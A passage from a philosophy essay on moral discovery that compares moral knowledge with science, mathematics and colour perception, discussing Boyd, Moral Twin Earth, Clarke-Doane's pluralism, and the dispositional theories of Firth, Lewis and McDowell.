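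Sturgeon also proposed a test. If a fact is irrelevant to someone's belief, she would have held the belief even if the fact had been otherwise. If the children had not been doing wrong, something else about their act would also have been different, because acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. They might have been washing the cat, for example, and you would not have thought that was wrong.

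Harman might ask us to imagine instead that the children burn the cat exactly as before, but that burning cats isn't wrong. Sturgeon answered that this amounts to supposing that our moral theory is false. If we also suppose that the physicist's theory is false and there are no protons, she will still say "there goes a proton" when she sees the trail, because of her training. So if we treat the two cases alike, observers in both would still make their judgments even if their theories were false.

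Sayre-McCord applies the test to a woman who thinks her salary is unjust because justice requires equal pay for equal work. If she has reason to think she would change her mind if she learned that her colleagues earn the same, she can reasonably hold that she believes her salary is unjust because it is unjust. She might be wrong about what justice requires, but any test of whether someone's beliefs respond to the facts relies on a view of what the facts are.

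In his reply, Harman argued that passing Sturgeon's test is not enough. Someone who thinks that moral properties depend on natural ones but have no effects of their own would still agree that if the children's act had not been wrong, it would have been different and you would have judged it differently. Similarly, if a sprinter's shadow had not crossed the line first on a sunny day, he would not have won, but the shadow's crossing the line does not explain his victory. Harman wanted an account of *how* the wrongness of an act affects the person who condemns it, since the wrongness presumably does not change the light that reaches her eyes.

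I think Harman is right about the test, but a naturalist of Boyd's kind can supply the account he asks for. The damage an act does affects people in familiar ways, so if the act's wrongness consists largely in that damage, the wrongness affects them too. Harman could object that the damage explains these effects by itself and that calling it "wrong" adds nothing. The naturalist can answer that H2O explains why a cup of water boils, and nobody infers that water explains nothing. Who is right depends on whether wrongness is that natural property, as water is H2O, and the argument about explanation cannot settle that.

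### Moral Twin Earth

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet very like ours except that its lakes contain a liquid with the chemical formula XYZ instead of H2O. The inhabitants call it "water". Visitors from Earth at first assume the word means what it means at home, but after analysing the liquid they report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ. If an Earthling says "water is H2O" and a Twin Earthling says "water is not H2O", they don't disagree, because they are talking about different liquids.

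Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, argue that the comparison with water would make moral disagreements disappear in the same way. They take Boyd to hold that each moral term refers, even in talk about merely possible situations, to the one natural property that regulates how humans use it.

Their best-known case is Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use "good" and "right" much as we do, to assess people, acts and institutions and to decide what to do. But different natural properties regulate these words there. In the usual version, a consequentialist theory, on which an act's rightness depends on how good its results are, describes the property that regulates "right" on Earth, and a non-consequentialist theory describes the one on Moral Twin Earth. So an Earthling who has thought carefully about the footbridge will say it is right to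 push the man, and her equally careful twin will say it is not.

The argument against Boyd goes as follows.

1. If moral terms work as Boyd thinks, "right" refers to whatever natural property regulates its use.
2. Different properties regulate its use on Earth and on Moral Twin Earth.
3. So if Boyd is right, the Earthling and her twin mean different things by "right", and both may be speaking truly.
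4. If that were so, the case should strike competent speakers as Putnam's does, as one in which people talk past each other.
5. It strikes them instead as a real disagreement about whether to push the man.
6. So moral terms do not work as Boyd thinks.

Horgan and Timmons call a relativist theory of a word "chauvinistic" if it ties meaning so closely to one group's usage that real disagreements vanish. This charge is awkward for Boyd because he wanted ethics to be as objective as science.

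One reply is that step 2 is harder to arrange than it looks. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* argues that Boyd's own theory is enough to answer the objection. In one of Boyd's examples, the interests of kings and nobles influenced the sixteenth-century doctrine of the divine right of kings more than human well-being did, but he thinks the doctrine could persuade people only because talk of rights was elsewhere connected with the needs of ordinary people. Speakers on Moral Twin Earth might likewise refer to the same human goods as we do, with one side making more mistakes. If human goods had *no* influence on what the twins called "right", Boyd could deny that the word was a moral one, because translators identify moral words in other languages by their connection with human goods and harms.

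This reply deals with the most extreme versions of the case. It is less effective against a version in which both communities care about the same needs but balance them in different and equally stable ways, as Ruth and Daniel balance honesty and kindness.

Some realists accept the conclusion in step 3 and say that the two communities only seem to disagree. They suggest that readers have missed hidden details of the case or cannot imagine it properly. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* defends Horgan and Timmons against this reply.

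### What the intuitions can show

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, grants that people have the intuition in step 5 but denies that it is evidence about what "right" means. She first objects that the usual description of the case begs the question, because saying that the twins use the word "right" already suggests that their word means what ours does. Linguists normally treat words with different meanings as different words. She therefore gives the twins a word "R", which they use much as we use "right".

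Her main objection is that readers are then judging whether they disagree with speakers of a language they don't speak. A theory of what "right" means is an empirical theory about English, so the proper evidence for it is how English speakers use the word and which uses they find acceptable. Their intuitions about "R" would be relevant only if knowing how to use "right" included an implicit grasp of whatever determines its reference in any situation. Dowell thinks this is far too much to expect of ordinary speakers, given what is known about how people learn languages. She allows that further evidence might show that the intuitions are relevant after all, but considers it very unlikely.

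This seems to me a serious objection to relying on Moral Twin Earth. However, in *Moral Language and Moral Discovery*, Muñoz restates the problem as one about moral discovery in our own language, with no second planet. Suppose social scientists established that pleasure had regulated our use of "good" all along. If "good" worked like "water", they would have discovered that goodness is pleasure, and someone who still doubted it would be like someone who accepted the chemistry but doubted that water was H2O. But the person who doubted that goodness is pleasure could reasonably answer that people had been paying too much attention to pleasure. Moore's question seems open again, and Dowell's objection does not apply, because no foreign language is involved.

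Boyd could say that pleasure might influence what people now call good without regulating the word in his sense, since regulation depends on how their beliefs develop over a long period. That is fair, but even if the scientists showed that people's beliefs had steadily moved closer to the truth about pleasure, she could still wonder whether this was an improvement.

*The 2-D Argument Against Metaethical Naturalism* (2016) points to another difference between "water" and moral words. If we learned that our lakes had always contained XYZ, we would conclude that water is XYZ. But if we assume that they contain H2O and merely imagine them full of XYZ, the imagined liquid is not water. So whether XYZ counts as water depends on whether we suppose that the XYZ situation is actual. Moral words do not seem to work this way. If we picture a society that tortures strangers for fun, we judge it the same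 way whether we suppose that it is ours or only that it might have been.

Sayre-McCord argues in *Good on Twin Earth* that we let chemists tell us what water is but do not let scientists tell us what is just. We reclassify things as just or unjust when we change our *moral* theory, and science matters only where that theory makes it relevant. He suggests that the kinds that regulate moral beliefs are the ones that matter normatively, which need not be the ones that matter in causal explanations. This fits ordinary moral argument better than the comparison with water does. But an agent who doesn't know which criteria of value are correct won't know which kinds matter normatively either.

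### Magnets and practical roles

A realist can also try to show that both communities refer to the same property, even though different properties regulate their use of moral words. Some philosophers think that words tend to refer to properties that mark real divisions in the world, an idea called *reference magnetism*. "Green", for example, refers to being green and not to being green until 2050 and blue afterwards, although everything people have said so far fits both. If rightness is one of these properties, the Earthling and her twin are both talking about it, and at least one of them is wrong about the footbridge.

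Timothy Williamson takes up a related problem in *Good as Usual* (2025). Street objected to Boyd that another community's word for "good" could have picked out a different property, and that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would show whose sense was better. Williamson answers that both communities could still be stating truths that do not depend on their attitudes, and that only the choice of which truths to state does. He adds that they can still disagree about whose distinction is more natural.

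Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts most of this but thinks it leaves out the practical problem. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth could know everything about both properties. She would know that she ought to kill one person to save five, and also that she "twin-ought" not to, but she would still have to decide which to act on. Learning that the English word "ought" refers to the first property would not help her decide.

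Learning that the first property is more natural will not help either. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Matti Eklund, in which two communities apply "tasty" to different foods. If one community's word turned out to track a particular chemical element, this would not show that its members had better taste. And if "natural" means something like "fit to guide action", the twins will have a corresponding word, "twin-natural", and their own property will be more twin-natural than the first.

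A realist may reply that knowing what one ought to do just *is* having settled what to do. Clarke-Doane asks what "settled" means here. If it describes a further fact, that fact will have a twin version too. If it expresses a commitment, then commitment rather than knowledge has closed the question, as expressivists believe.

He thinks his objection applies to every view on which judgements about what we ought to do state facts, not only to naturalism. But it may prove less than it seems to. We still have to decide for ourselves whatever the facts are, but some facts might be the right ones to base our decisions on. The difficulty for someone looking for the correct criteria is that "right", used in this way, also has a twin.

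Other philosophers start from the role that "right" plays in both communities, which use it to decide what to do and to criticise those who do otherwise. If this practical role gives the word its meaning, the Earthling and her twin mean the same thing and really disagree. But a naturalist must then explain how the same role selects one natural property when different properties regulate the word on the two planets. If it selects none, the communities may share only a way of expressing their decisions. The naturalist could instead accept that the communities refer to different properties and say that their conflict lies in what they decide to do. This preserves Boyd's theory of reference, but then neither community need be mistaken about any fact.

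### What an agent would investigate

If Boyd is right, Ruth and Daniel should study more cases than their uncle's. They could compare families and hospitals that tell dying people painful truths with those that tell kind lies, and find out how patients fare, whether relatives still trust one another, and whether people can find ways to make honesty and kindness support each other. Boyd believes that agreement on non-moral facts would remove almost all disagreement about everyday moral questions. Ruth and Daniel agree on the facts about their uncle, but they may disagree about what happens to people who get used to comforting lies.

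If they came to agree about that too and still ranked the values differently, Boyd could say that neither ranking was better, just as neither of two patients may be healthier than the other. He expects some moral questions to be like this. But if he gave this answer whenever informed people disagreed, no one could test his prediction that they will mostly agree.

Boyd says he would be wrong if human goods did not fit together as well as he hopes. There might be two stable ways of organising a society, each of which neglects some important need, with no possible reform that combined their advantages. Children in each would grow up feeling most strongly the needs their own society took seriously. "Good" would then refer partly to one arrangement and partly to the other, and Boyd accepts that moral realism as people normally understand it would be false. He thinks there would still be facts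 about each arrangement for its members to discover.

Historians and social scientists could look for such a pair of societies, so an agent who adopted this model would at least know what kind of evidence should worry her. Eleanor would find the model less useful, because Boyd's cluster consists of human goods. She could learn a great deal about how eating meat benefits and harms people without learning whether the needs of pigs should count too.

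## Euclid's parallel postulate: moral discovery as mathematical discovery

Eleanor does not seem to need an experiment to find out whether pigs' needs count. Scientists can tell her what pigs feel, but after that she can only think. In this respect her question is more like one about prime numbers than one about water, and philosophers have compared ethics with mathematics since Plato.

The comparison is especially useful to non-naturalist realists, who claim that moral facts cause nothing and that the basic moral truths could not have been otherwise. These claims seem less odd because most people would say the same about numbers. The number 7 has no effects, it could not have failed to be prime, and we can know that it is prime without doing experiments.

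Moore used arithmetic to explain moral error as well. In a passage that Clarke-Doane (2024) quotes in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, a man adding 5, 7 and 9 mistakes 5 + 7 for 25 and so gets 34. His answer doesn't make us doubt arithmetic. Moore thought that people who disagree about ethics have made the same kind of mistake, but are much harder to convince because the subject is so intricate.

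Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), held that there are irreducible truths about reasons, such as that we all have a reason to want to avoid agony. He thought they resemble mathematical truths in being necessary and in requiring no strange objects or forces in the world. T. M. Scanlon defends a version of this view in *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014). He divides inquiry into domains such as mathematics, science and practical reasoning, each with its own standards. On his view, once mathematicians looking for a prime between 13 and 19 have found 17, there is no further question for metaphysicians about whether it *really* exists. Similarly, Scanlon thinks we find out what reasons there are by thinking carefully about reasons, provided that our conclusions don't conflict with science or another domain. *Normative realism and ontology* (Scanlon 2017) clarifies this view in reply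 to Clarke-Doane and other critics.

### Proofs and axioms

James Rachels objected that mathematicians have proofs and moral philosophers do not. Clarke-Doane's *Moral Epistemology: The Mathematics Analogy* (2014) answers that a proof shows only that a theorem follows from certain axioms. Anyone can prove moral theorems in that sense. If lying is always wrong, it follows that Daniel should not lie to his uncle, but this proof helps him only if he knows that lying is always wrong.

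Axioms are often more doubtful than the theorems they imply, as Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1907. This counts against a reply Rachels might make, that the axioms of mathematics are self-evident and those of ethics are not. Clarke-Doane's example is the axiom of Replacement in set theory. Roughly, if you replace each member of a set with something else according to a definite rule, the results also form a set. The axiom has startling consequences about enormous infinite sets, but it also implies that you can count past all the whole numbers and then through a second endless series. Most people who understand this last claim find it plausible. Clarke-Doane thinks the axiom is plausible because it implies results like this one.

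Gödel defended a similar view. He thought that intuitions support axioms in the way that observations support laws of nature (Ash and Clarke-Doane 2023, *Intuition and Observation*). A philosopher who accepts a moral principle because it gives the right verdicts in trolley cases reasons in much the same way, by reflective equilibrium.

Mathematicians also disagree more than outsiders suppose. Hermann Weyl rejected a basic principle of calculus, and Edward Nelson rejected the axiom that every whole number has a successor. Few people take part in these disputes, but Clarke-Doane argues that the relevant measure is the proportion who disagree among people who have a view. Most mathematicians have no serious view about which axioms are true, because they work on what follows from them. He adds that disagreement about axioms is harder to explain away than moral disagreement, because it usually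 doesn't reflect self-interest or religion, as moral disagreement often does.

Everyone agrees that 1 + 1 = 2, and nearly everyone agrees that burning babies for fun is wrong, but neither claim settles much. Nelson could accept that 1 + 1 = 2 and still reject standard arithmetic, just as Ruth and Daniel can agree about the drowning child and still disagree about their uncle.

### Explaining how we could be reliable

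Even if mathematicians and moral philosophers reason in similar ways, that similarity does not explain why their reasoning leads to the truth. Paul Benacerraf raised this problem for mathematics in 1973, and Hartry Field later gave it its best-known form. As Clarke-Doane explains in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, Field lets realists assume that their mathematical beliefs are true and justified, and asks them only to explain why those beliefs match the facts so well.

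We can explain why eyesight is reliable. Light travels from a cup to the eye, and animals that misjudged the position of nearby objects tended to leave fewer descendants. Numbers reflect no light and have no other effects. Field compares the mathematician to someone whose beliefs about a remote village in Nepal are nearly all correct, although nothing connects him with the village. If his accuracy seemed impossible to explain even in principle, we would begin to doubt it.

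Non-naturalist realists face the same challenge. If the wrongness of lying has no effects, it did not cause Ruth to believe that lying is wrong. Her upbringing did, and natural selection may have contributed. Street's evolutionary argument starts from the influence of natural selection on such beliefs.

Ruth's beliefs could have turned out differently even if, as a realist may reply, basic moral truths are necessary and could not have. Clarke-Doane, in *Objectivity and Evaluation*, puts the problem in terms of *safety*. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have had a false belief by using the same method. If Ruth could easily have grown up ranking kindness first, and only one ranking is correct, her belief is not safe even if she happens to be right.

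Parfit answered that something can be reliable about numbers even though numbers have no effect on it, as computers are when they solve mathematical problems. But computers are reliable because people who already knew some arithmetic designed and tested them. Parfit would need something that made our moral beliefs reliable in a similar way. Natural selection is not an obvious candidate, because it favours traits that lead to more descendants, whether or not the resulting moral beliefs are true.

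### Support from physics

Harman doubted that moral facts explain our moral beliefs, and he thought mathematics had better support than morality. Physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so their success gives us some reason to believe the mathematics, but it gives moral principles no such support because physicists never need them.

Clarke-Doane doubts that this separates the two subjects so neatly. Field tried to show that physicists could in principle state their theories without referring to numbers. He also found mathematical explanations puzzling. An electron's charge affects how bodies move, but nobody thinks a mathematical function does, so it seems "rather like magic" that mentioning one should explain anything. If Field is right, mathematics is a convenient shorthand, and the success of physics doesn't show that mathematics is true.

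Paul Horwich defends a more careful version of Harman's contrast. He thinks a mathematical theory gains support from science when it belongs to the best explanation of what we observe and describes physical things, as the geometry in general relativity describes spacetime. Nobody has established a comparable way of justifying moral beliefs. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, answers that modern physics provides no useful line between the physical and the mathematical. Physicists describe charged particles with "internal spaces", for example, and he can't see why our beliefs about those should be easier to explain than our beliefs about numbers.

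I think Harman's contrast still holds to some extent. If engineers' arithmetic were badly wrong, their bridges would fall down, but nothing so obvious happens to a family that ranks honesty and kindness wrongly. However, this check covers only the mathematics that people apply, so it gives little support to the more remote parts of set theory, which many realists also believe.

Clarke-Doane concludes that anyone who rejects moral realism because moral knowledge would be mysterious should reject mathematical realism too. Even if he is right, this helps Ruth and Daniel only if mathematical realists can answer Field.

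### Two geometries

The best answer may come from geometry. According to Euclid's parallel postulate, if a straight line crosses two others and the inside angles on one side of it add up to less than 180°, those two lines will eventually meet on that side. Given Euclid's other assumptions, this is equivalent to saying that through any point not on a given line, there is exactly one line that never meets the given line.

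Mathematicians tried for about two thousand years to prove the postulate from Euclid's other assumptions. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri supposed it was false, derived a series of strange results, and decided they were absurd enough to prove the postulate, though he had not found a contradiction. He had proved some early theorems of what mathematicians now call hyperbolic geometry.

The two geometries differ in the sum of a triangle's angles. Take a triangle with corners A, B and C. Draw a line through A that copies the angle at B on the far side of AB, and another through A that copies the angle at C on the far side of AC. One can prove without the postulate that neither line meets the line through B and C.

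In Euclidean geometry, only one line through A does not meet the line through B and C, so the two new lines must be the same. The triangle's three angles therefore fit together along a straight line at A and add up to 180°. In hyperbolic geometry, many lines through A do not meet the line through B and C. The two new lines are different, and the three angles add up to less than 180°. They might be 60°, 50° and 40°, for instance. The larger the triangle's area, the further the total falls below 180°.

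Eugenio Beltrami's work showed in 1868 that hyperbolic geometry is consistent if Euclid's is. Suppose "point" means a point inside a given circle and "line" means a chord, a straight segment joining two points on the circle. Given a chord and a point not on it, many chords pass through the point without meeting the first chord. With suitable definitions of distance and angle, every theorem of hyperbolic geometry becomes a Euclidean theorem about chords, so a contradiction in hyperbolic geometry would also give a contradiction in Euclid's.

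Physicists can investigate which geometry fits the space we live in. But Clarke-Doane thinks it is misconceived to ask, in pure mathematics, whether the postulate is true, because it is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic lines. Someone who asks which of these are the *real* lines can only be asking what we mean by "line". A geometer can still make mistakes, for example by claiming that the angles of a Euclidean triangle add up to 170°. But a geometer who says that the angles of a Euclidean triangle add up to 180° does not disagree with one who says that the angles of a hyperbolic triangle add up to 150°.

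### Making the target bigger

*Pluralists* about mathematics extend this treatment to other branches, including set theory. Mathematicians have argued about the axiom of Choice, according to which, for any collection of non-empty sets that do not overlap, there is a set containing exactly one member of each. Pluralists think the axiom is true of some things, which we might call sets, and false of other set-like things, which Clarke-Doane calls "shmets". On this view, both exist independently of us, so neither side need be wrong.

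This gives the pluralist an answer to Field. If mathematicians had adopted different consistent axioms, they would have had true beliefs about something else, so it is no longer surprising that they have true beliefs. J. C. Beall compared this to making a target bigger so that it is easier to hit. The pluralist must add that mathematicians who adopt different axioms mean something different by their words, since otherwise some of them would be wrong about sets.

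*Hierarchical Multiverse of Sets* (2023) raises the objection that radical pluralists give up objectivity even for statements that mathematical intuition supports. Clarke-Doane himself exempts arithmetic from his pluralism. If a computer searched forever for a proof that 0 = 1 from some set of axioms, we want to say that it either would or would not find one. But logicians can use arithmetic to state whether the axioms are consistent, so a pluralist about all of arithmetic would have to accept different answers to that question and could not say, once and for all, which theories are consistent.

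Pluralism may be easier to defend in ethics than in mathematics, because it requires no new objects. The acts already exist, and those that are right if honesty comes first have something in common, as do those that are right if kindness comes first. Clarke-Doane counts Boyd and Scanlon as pluralists. Scanlon's standard for truth allows any coherent way of talking that doesn't conflict with other domains. David Enoch objected that people could talk just as coherently about "counter-reasons", which favour different acts.

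Ruth could then explain why her moral beliefs are reliable. They are true of one property, and if she had grown up with Daniel's values, her beliefs would have been true of another. But Kelly and McGrath's believer in random killing could give the same explanation, as long as he is consistent. Such a pluralist could show Daniel an error in his reasoning, but could not tell him that he had started from the wrong ranking.

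### What is left to decide

Once two geometers realise that they have been talking about different kinds of line, they have nothing left to argue about. Ruth and Daniel might similarly agree that they ought₁ to tell their uncle the truth and ought₂ to tell him that his son forgave him, where each "ought" stands for a different moral-like property, but they would still have to give him an answer. They can't each act on their own "ought", because he has asked them both and they can't do both things.

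The visitor to Moral Twin Earth was in the same position. Clarke-Doane developed the argument in his book *Morality and Mathematics* (2020). He thinks it shows that knowing what we ought to do never settles what to do, even if there is only one correct morality. His argument uses a rule of logic called *weakening*. If a conclusion follows from a premise, it still follows when you add another premise.

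1. Suppose that knowing we ought to kill one person to save five were enough to settle whether to do it.
2. Then it would still be enough if we learned something else as well.
3. But we can define another property, ought*, such that we ought* not to kill the one. Once we know both facts, we can wonder which to act on.
4. So knowing that we ought to kill the one was not enough to settle the matter.

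Clarke-Doane admits that the rule does not strictly apply, because it concerns conclusions that are true or false, and a decision is neither. I think this is a bigger problem than he allows. People often settle a question on good grounds and reopen it when they learn more, so hesitating over a new fact does not show that we had never settled anything.

Some new "oughts" don't make us hesitate, either. In *The Normative Pluriverse*, Eklund (2020) defines ought+, which is just like ought except that nobody ever ought+ to help someone cross the street on a Thursday. There is such a property, but nobody would feel torn about helping a blind man cross on a Thursday. A realist could say the same about ought*. There are many such properties, but we care about what we ought to do and have reason to do, whereas hardly anyone cares which mathematical objects are the real sets.

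Eklund thinks pluralists can repair the argument by appealing to the practical role of a word like "ought", which he calls its *normative role*. Ought+ may not be a serious rival, because perhaps no possible word with the role of "ought" stands for it. But if two words had the same role and applied to different acts, it would seem dogmatic to insist on ours merely because it is ours. A realist can reply that words with that role could stand for only one property, but like a naturalist responding to the Moral Twin Earth argument, she would have to explain why.

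### Closing the question

Other critics have tried to show that knowing what we ought to do settles what to do. Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review* (2023), suggests that a person who understands the word "ought" cannot calmly accept that she ought to do something while having no intention of doing it. If Ruth learns that another community would tell a kind lie, Berry says, she may reconsider whether she ought to tell the truth, but not whether to do what she ought. This fits how people usually deliberate, but Clarke-Doane can again answer that a commitment, in this case the intention, has settled what to do.

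Sarah McGrath objects that some facts clearly do settle questions, since knowing what will happen settles what to expect. She also suggests that "ought" may have no rivals, since perhaps nothing could be relevantly like ought without being ought, just as some philosophers think nothing could be almost but not quite consciousness. Clarke-Doane replies to the first objection that someone who accepts an argument's premises may still wonder whether to draw its conclusion if she doubts the rule of logic that connects them. A realist might welcome this comparison, since few people think such doubts make logic useless for deciding what to believe.

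Clarke-Doane answers the second by saying that the argument does not need rivals. Even without them, we could ask whether to consult moral properties at all. To decide whether to help a drowning child, you need to know that he is drowning and that you can reach him, but you don't need to check that helping has the property of being good. Clarke-Doane says you should help the child even if helping somehow lacked that property. He repeated this point in 2026 when he considered whether Williamson could escape the problem by denying that there are any twin properties. It would also be his natural reply to Lee's *The Inconsistency of a Normative Pluriverse* (2025), which argues that the idea of rival "oughts" is contradictory because there is a limit to what can count as ought-like.

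But the drowning child is an easy case, because there is no reason not to save him. Ruth and Daniel want to know which facts about their uncle should decide the matter. If they stop asking what they ought to do, it is unclear what they are still trying to find out.

Clarke-Doane answers that Ruth and Daniel are trying to make a decision rather than discover a fact. He calls such practical questions "objective" because, unlike the question about parallel lines, they allow only one answer. Eklund objects that this is a strange use of the word. An agent who can take only one of several actions must choose one, but this doesn't show that her choice is correct or that another agent should make the same one. Ruth and Daniel would have to give their uncle a single answer even if neither answer were better.

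Eklund also doubts that moving from facts to decisions avoids the problem. If "what to do" stands for anything other than an actual decision, there could be a rival, "what to do*", and the agent could wonder which to follow. If it stands for the decision itself, Clarke-Doane has only distinguished believing that one should act from deciding to act, and many realists already accept that distinction.

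Berry raises a different doubt about practical questions. Clarke-Doane thinks we cannot be pluralists about them because we have to take a stand, but Berry sees no reason why taking a stand should commit us to thinking that our choice fits the facts better than the alternatives. Ruth could decide, after careful thought, to tell her uncle the truth without supposing that Daniel had missed a fact.

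## The colour red: moral discovery as perception

People often think that someone who disagrees with them about morality has missed something. If a man jokes about a colleague's stammer, everyone else at the table may see at once that the joke is cruel, and wonder why he can't. Philosophers who take this talk of seeing seriously usually compare values with colours, which seem to depend on how people see even though people can be wrong about them.

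On the *dispositional* account of colour, which goes back to John Locke, a thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in normal conditions. A tomato in a closed fridge is red, although nobody can see it, because it would look red in daylight. A white wall under a red lamp looks red but is white. People can therefore be wrong about a colour and correct the mistake, for instance by taking a jumper from the back of a shop to the window.

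The account also makes colours depend on observers. An object reflects some proportion of the light at each wavelength, and *Colours as Observational Properties* explains that this "surface reflectance profile" determines what colour the object will appear. But surfaces with different profiles can look exactly alike, and physics alone gives no reason to group them. They count as the same colour because people see them as the same. Philosophers call properties like this *secondary qualities*, and contrast them with *primary qualities* such as shape, which things have regardless of how they affect anyone.

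The moral counterpart is that an act is wrong if and only if suitable observers would disapprove of it in suitable conditions. An act could then be wrong before anyone had thought about it, and a whole society could overlook its wrongness. But for colours, a suitable observer is someone whose sight is like most people's. A similar standard fails in ethics, because most people in a slaveholding society may approve of slavery.

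### Choosing the observer

Roderick Firth described a better observer in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). He thought that to call an act wrong is to say that *any* ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with disapproval. He required this observer to be:

- *omniscient* about non-moral facts;
- *omnipercipient*, or able to imagine all those facts vividly and at once;
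- *disinterested*, with no special concern for particular people;
- *dispassionate*, without emotions such as jealousy or love towards particular people;
- *consistent* in its reactions;
- *normal* in all other respects.

The observer is omniscient only about non-moral facts, because the definition would otherwise be circular. The observer does not have to exist, just as nobody has to be looking at a tomato for it to be red.

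Firth's observer would know exactly how the uncle would feel on hearing either answer. It is less clear that the observer should be dispassionate, since Ruth and Daniel's love for their uncle may help them notice what matters. The six traits also don't guarantee that ideal observers will agree, because normal people differ in temperament. If one observer would approve of the lie and another would disapprove, Firth's definition makes the lie neither right nor wrong.

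It is also unclear why anyone should care what this observer thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of someone deciding whether to steal a newspaper. Firth's observer might disapprove of the theft, drunken Vikings would cheer it, and zealous samurai would think it dishonourable. Calling one of these hypothetical reactions "wrongness" does not give the thief a reason to care about it and ignore the others. A theorist could make the observer an idealised version of the thief, but then different people may have different standards.

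David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1999) defines a value, roughly, as something that *we* would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) explains that to value something is to desire to desire it, so an addict who wishes he did not want his drug does not value it. It describes the ideal conditions as those of imaginative acquaintance, in which a person imagines the thing as fully as possible. Lewis thus asks for something like Firth's omnipercipience but does not require people to be disinterested or dispassionate, which keeps his account closer to actual people.

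Michael Smith explains the appeal of dispositional theories in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), his symposium with Lewis and Johnston, where Lewis first presented this theory. Moral judgements seem both to express beliefs and to motivate people, but many philosophers think that only desires can motivate. If a moral judgement is a belief about what people would desire in suitable conditions, it can be true or false and still be closely connected with desire.

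Ruth and Daniel could try Lewis's method by each imagining both answers as vividly as they can. If Ruth still wants to be someone who puts honesty first, and Daniel someone who puts kindness first, what follows depends on who counts as "we". On Nolan's reading of Lewis, that may depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and in the extreme case a speaker may speak only for himself. Egan (2012) calls this lack of convergence a recurring problem for dispositional theories in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*.

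Lewis may also not have captured what people mean by "value". He claimed that people investigating values ignore any possibility that values differ from what we are disposed to value, and that his theory explains why, because no such possibility exists. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, gives the example of someone who cares about keeping her surroundings extremely clean and neat but doubts that this has great value. Lewis could answer that she wants cleanliness without wanting to want it, but she might be content with her tidiness and still suspect that it isn't worth much.

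Svavarsdóttir thinks the theory may do better as a proposal to reform the concept of value. Its defenders could then say that we ask whether something is valuable in order to go through the thoughts and feelings ourselves. An oracle who gave us the answer would be as unwelcome as someone who named the murderer on the first page of a thriller. This might explain the unease about Eleanor, who took her friend's word that eating meat is wrong. It is less convincing for Ruth and Daniel, who would probably be grateful for an oracle.

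### Causing a response and meriting one

The best-known use of the colour comparison is John McDowell's reply to J. L. Mackie. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), Mackie argued that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the world, because they would give people reasons to act regardless of what those people wanted. Detecting them would require a faculty unlike our ordinary ways of knowing things. Someone who watched a deliberately cruel act would have to perceive the cruelty, the wrongness and the connection between them, since the act is wrong *because* it is cruel. Mackie thought that people claim such values exist when they make ordinary moral judgements, and he concluded that these judgements are false.

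McDowell replied in *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985) that Mackie had assumed a real value must resemble a primary quality, such as shape. A shape that demanded a response from everyone would be strange, but McDowell thought values could be real in the way colours are. A tomato's redness belongs to the tomato and is there for people to see, even though nobody could explain what redness is without mentioning how red things look.

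However, McDowell changed the comparison in an important way. A red thing merely *causes* people to have a certain experience, while a good or bad thing *merits* a certain response. *Are Moral Qualities Response‐dependent?* (Cuneo 2001) describes this as the view that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents. McDowell's model is danger. Many people are terrified of harmless spiders and feel no fear in a speeding car, but the car is more dangerous because it, unlike the spiders, merits fear.

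This fits moral criticism much better than the simple account does. People tell the man who mocked a stammer that he ought to be ashamed, and they support this by pointing to his colleague's embarrassment. Nobody thinks a colour-blind man has a *reason* to see red, or tries to argue him into it. Even if everyone at the table had laughed, a critic could still say the joke didn't deserve laughter. To say the same, a simple dispositional theorist would have to find something abnormal about the guests or the conditions.

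McDowell's account is difficult to apply because "merits" is itself an evaluative word. Ruth thinks that a kind lie to a dying man merits disapproval, and Daniel thinks it merits approval. They can't use the account to decide between these responses, because they would first have to know which one is merited. McDowell accepts that nobody can settle such questions from outside every ethical outlook. We can examine any of our responses, but only while relying on others, as sailors might repair a ship at sea plank by plank. This method is very close to reflective equilibrium, and it seems no better at correcting someone whose responses are mostly bad.

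López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, finds that McDowell's reply to Mackie can be read in two ways. One reading would vindicate realism but fail to answer Mackie, while the other answers him but threatens realism. This may be because "merits" can itself be understood in two ways. If some responses are merited whatever anyone thinks on reflection, Mackie can say that this fact is as strange as the values he rejected. If they are merited only by the standards of people with our sensibility, that is not strange, but values then depend on our attitudes.

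Lewis thought the dispute was partly about words. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he grants that Mackie is right "strictly speaking", because genuine values would have to meet an impossible condition. But he thought that, loosely speaking, we can call something a value even if it deserves the name only imperfectly. He considered the choice between speaking strictly and speaking loosely mainly a matter of temperament.

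### How values differ from colours

Simon Blackburn, who thinks that people project their attitudes onto the world, listed several differences between colours and values in *Errors and the Phenomenology of Value* (1985):

- Scientists understand how eyes detect colour and how this can go wrong. Nobody has found a comparable mechanism for detecting values.
- Someone can understand colour words without knowing that a thing's colour depends on its physical properties. But someone who thought that two acts could differ morally while being alike in every other way would not understand moral words.
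- People may care about a colour or not, as they please. If values were like colours, a society could perceive them perfectly and take no interest in them.
- A decision may be good as the act of a general and bad as the act of a father, but a red tomato is red whether we think of it as a fruit or as a purchase.
- If everything blue came to look red to everyone, there would be no blue things any more. If everyone came to think that maltreating animals was permissible, maltreating animals would still be wrong.

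The last difference is the most serious for the simple dispositional account. Jonathan Bennett illustrates secondary qualities with phenol-thio-urea, a chemical that tastes bitter to most people but has no taste to the rest. If the tasters died out, it would be natural to say that the chemical was no longer bitter, but not that cruelty had stopped being wrong because the people who minded it had died out.

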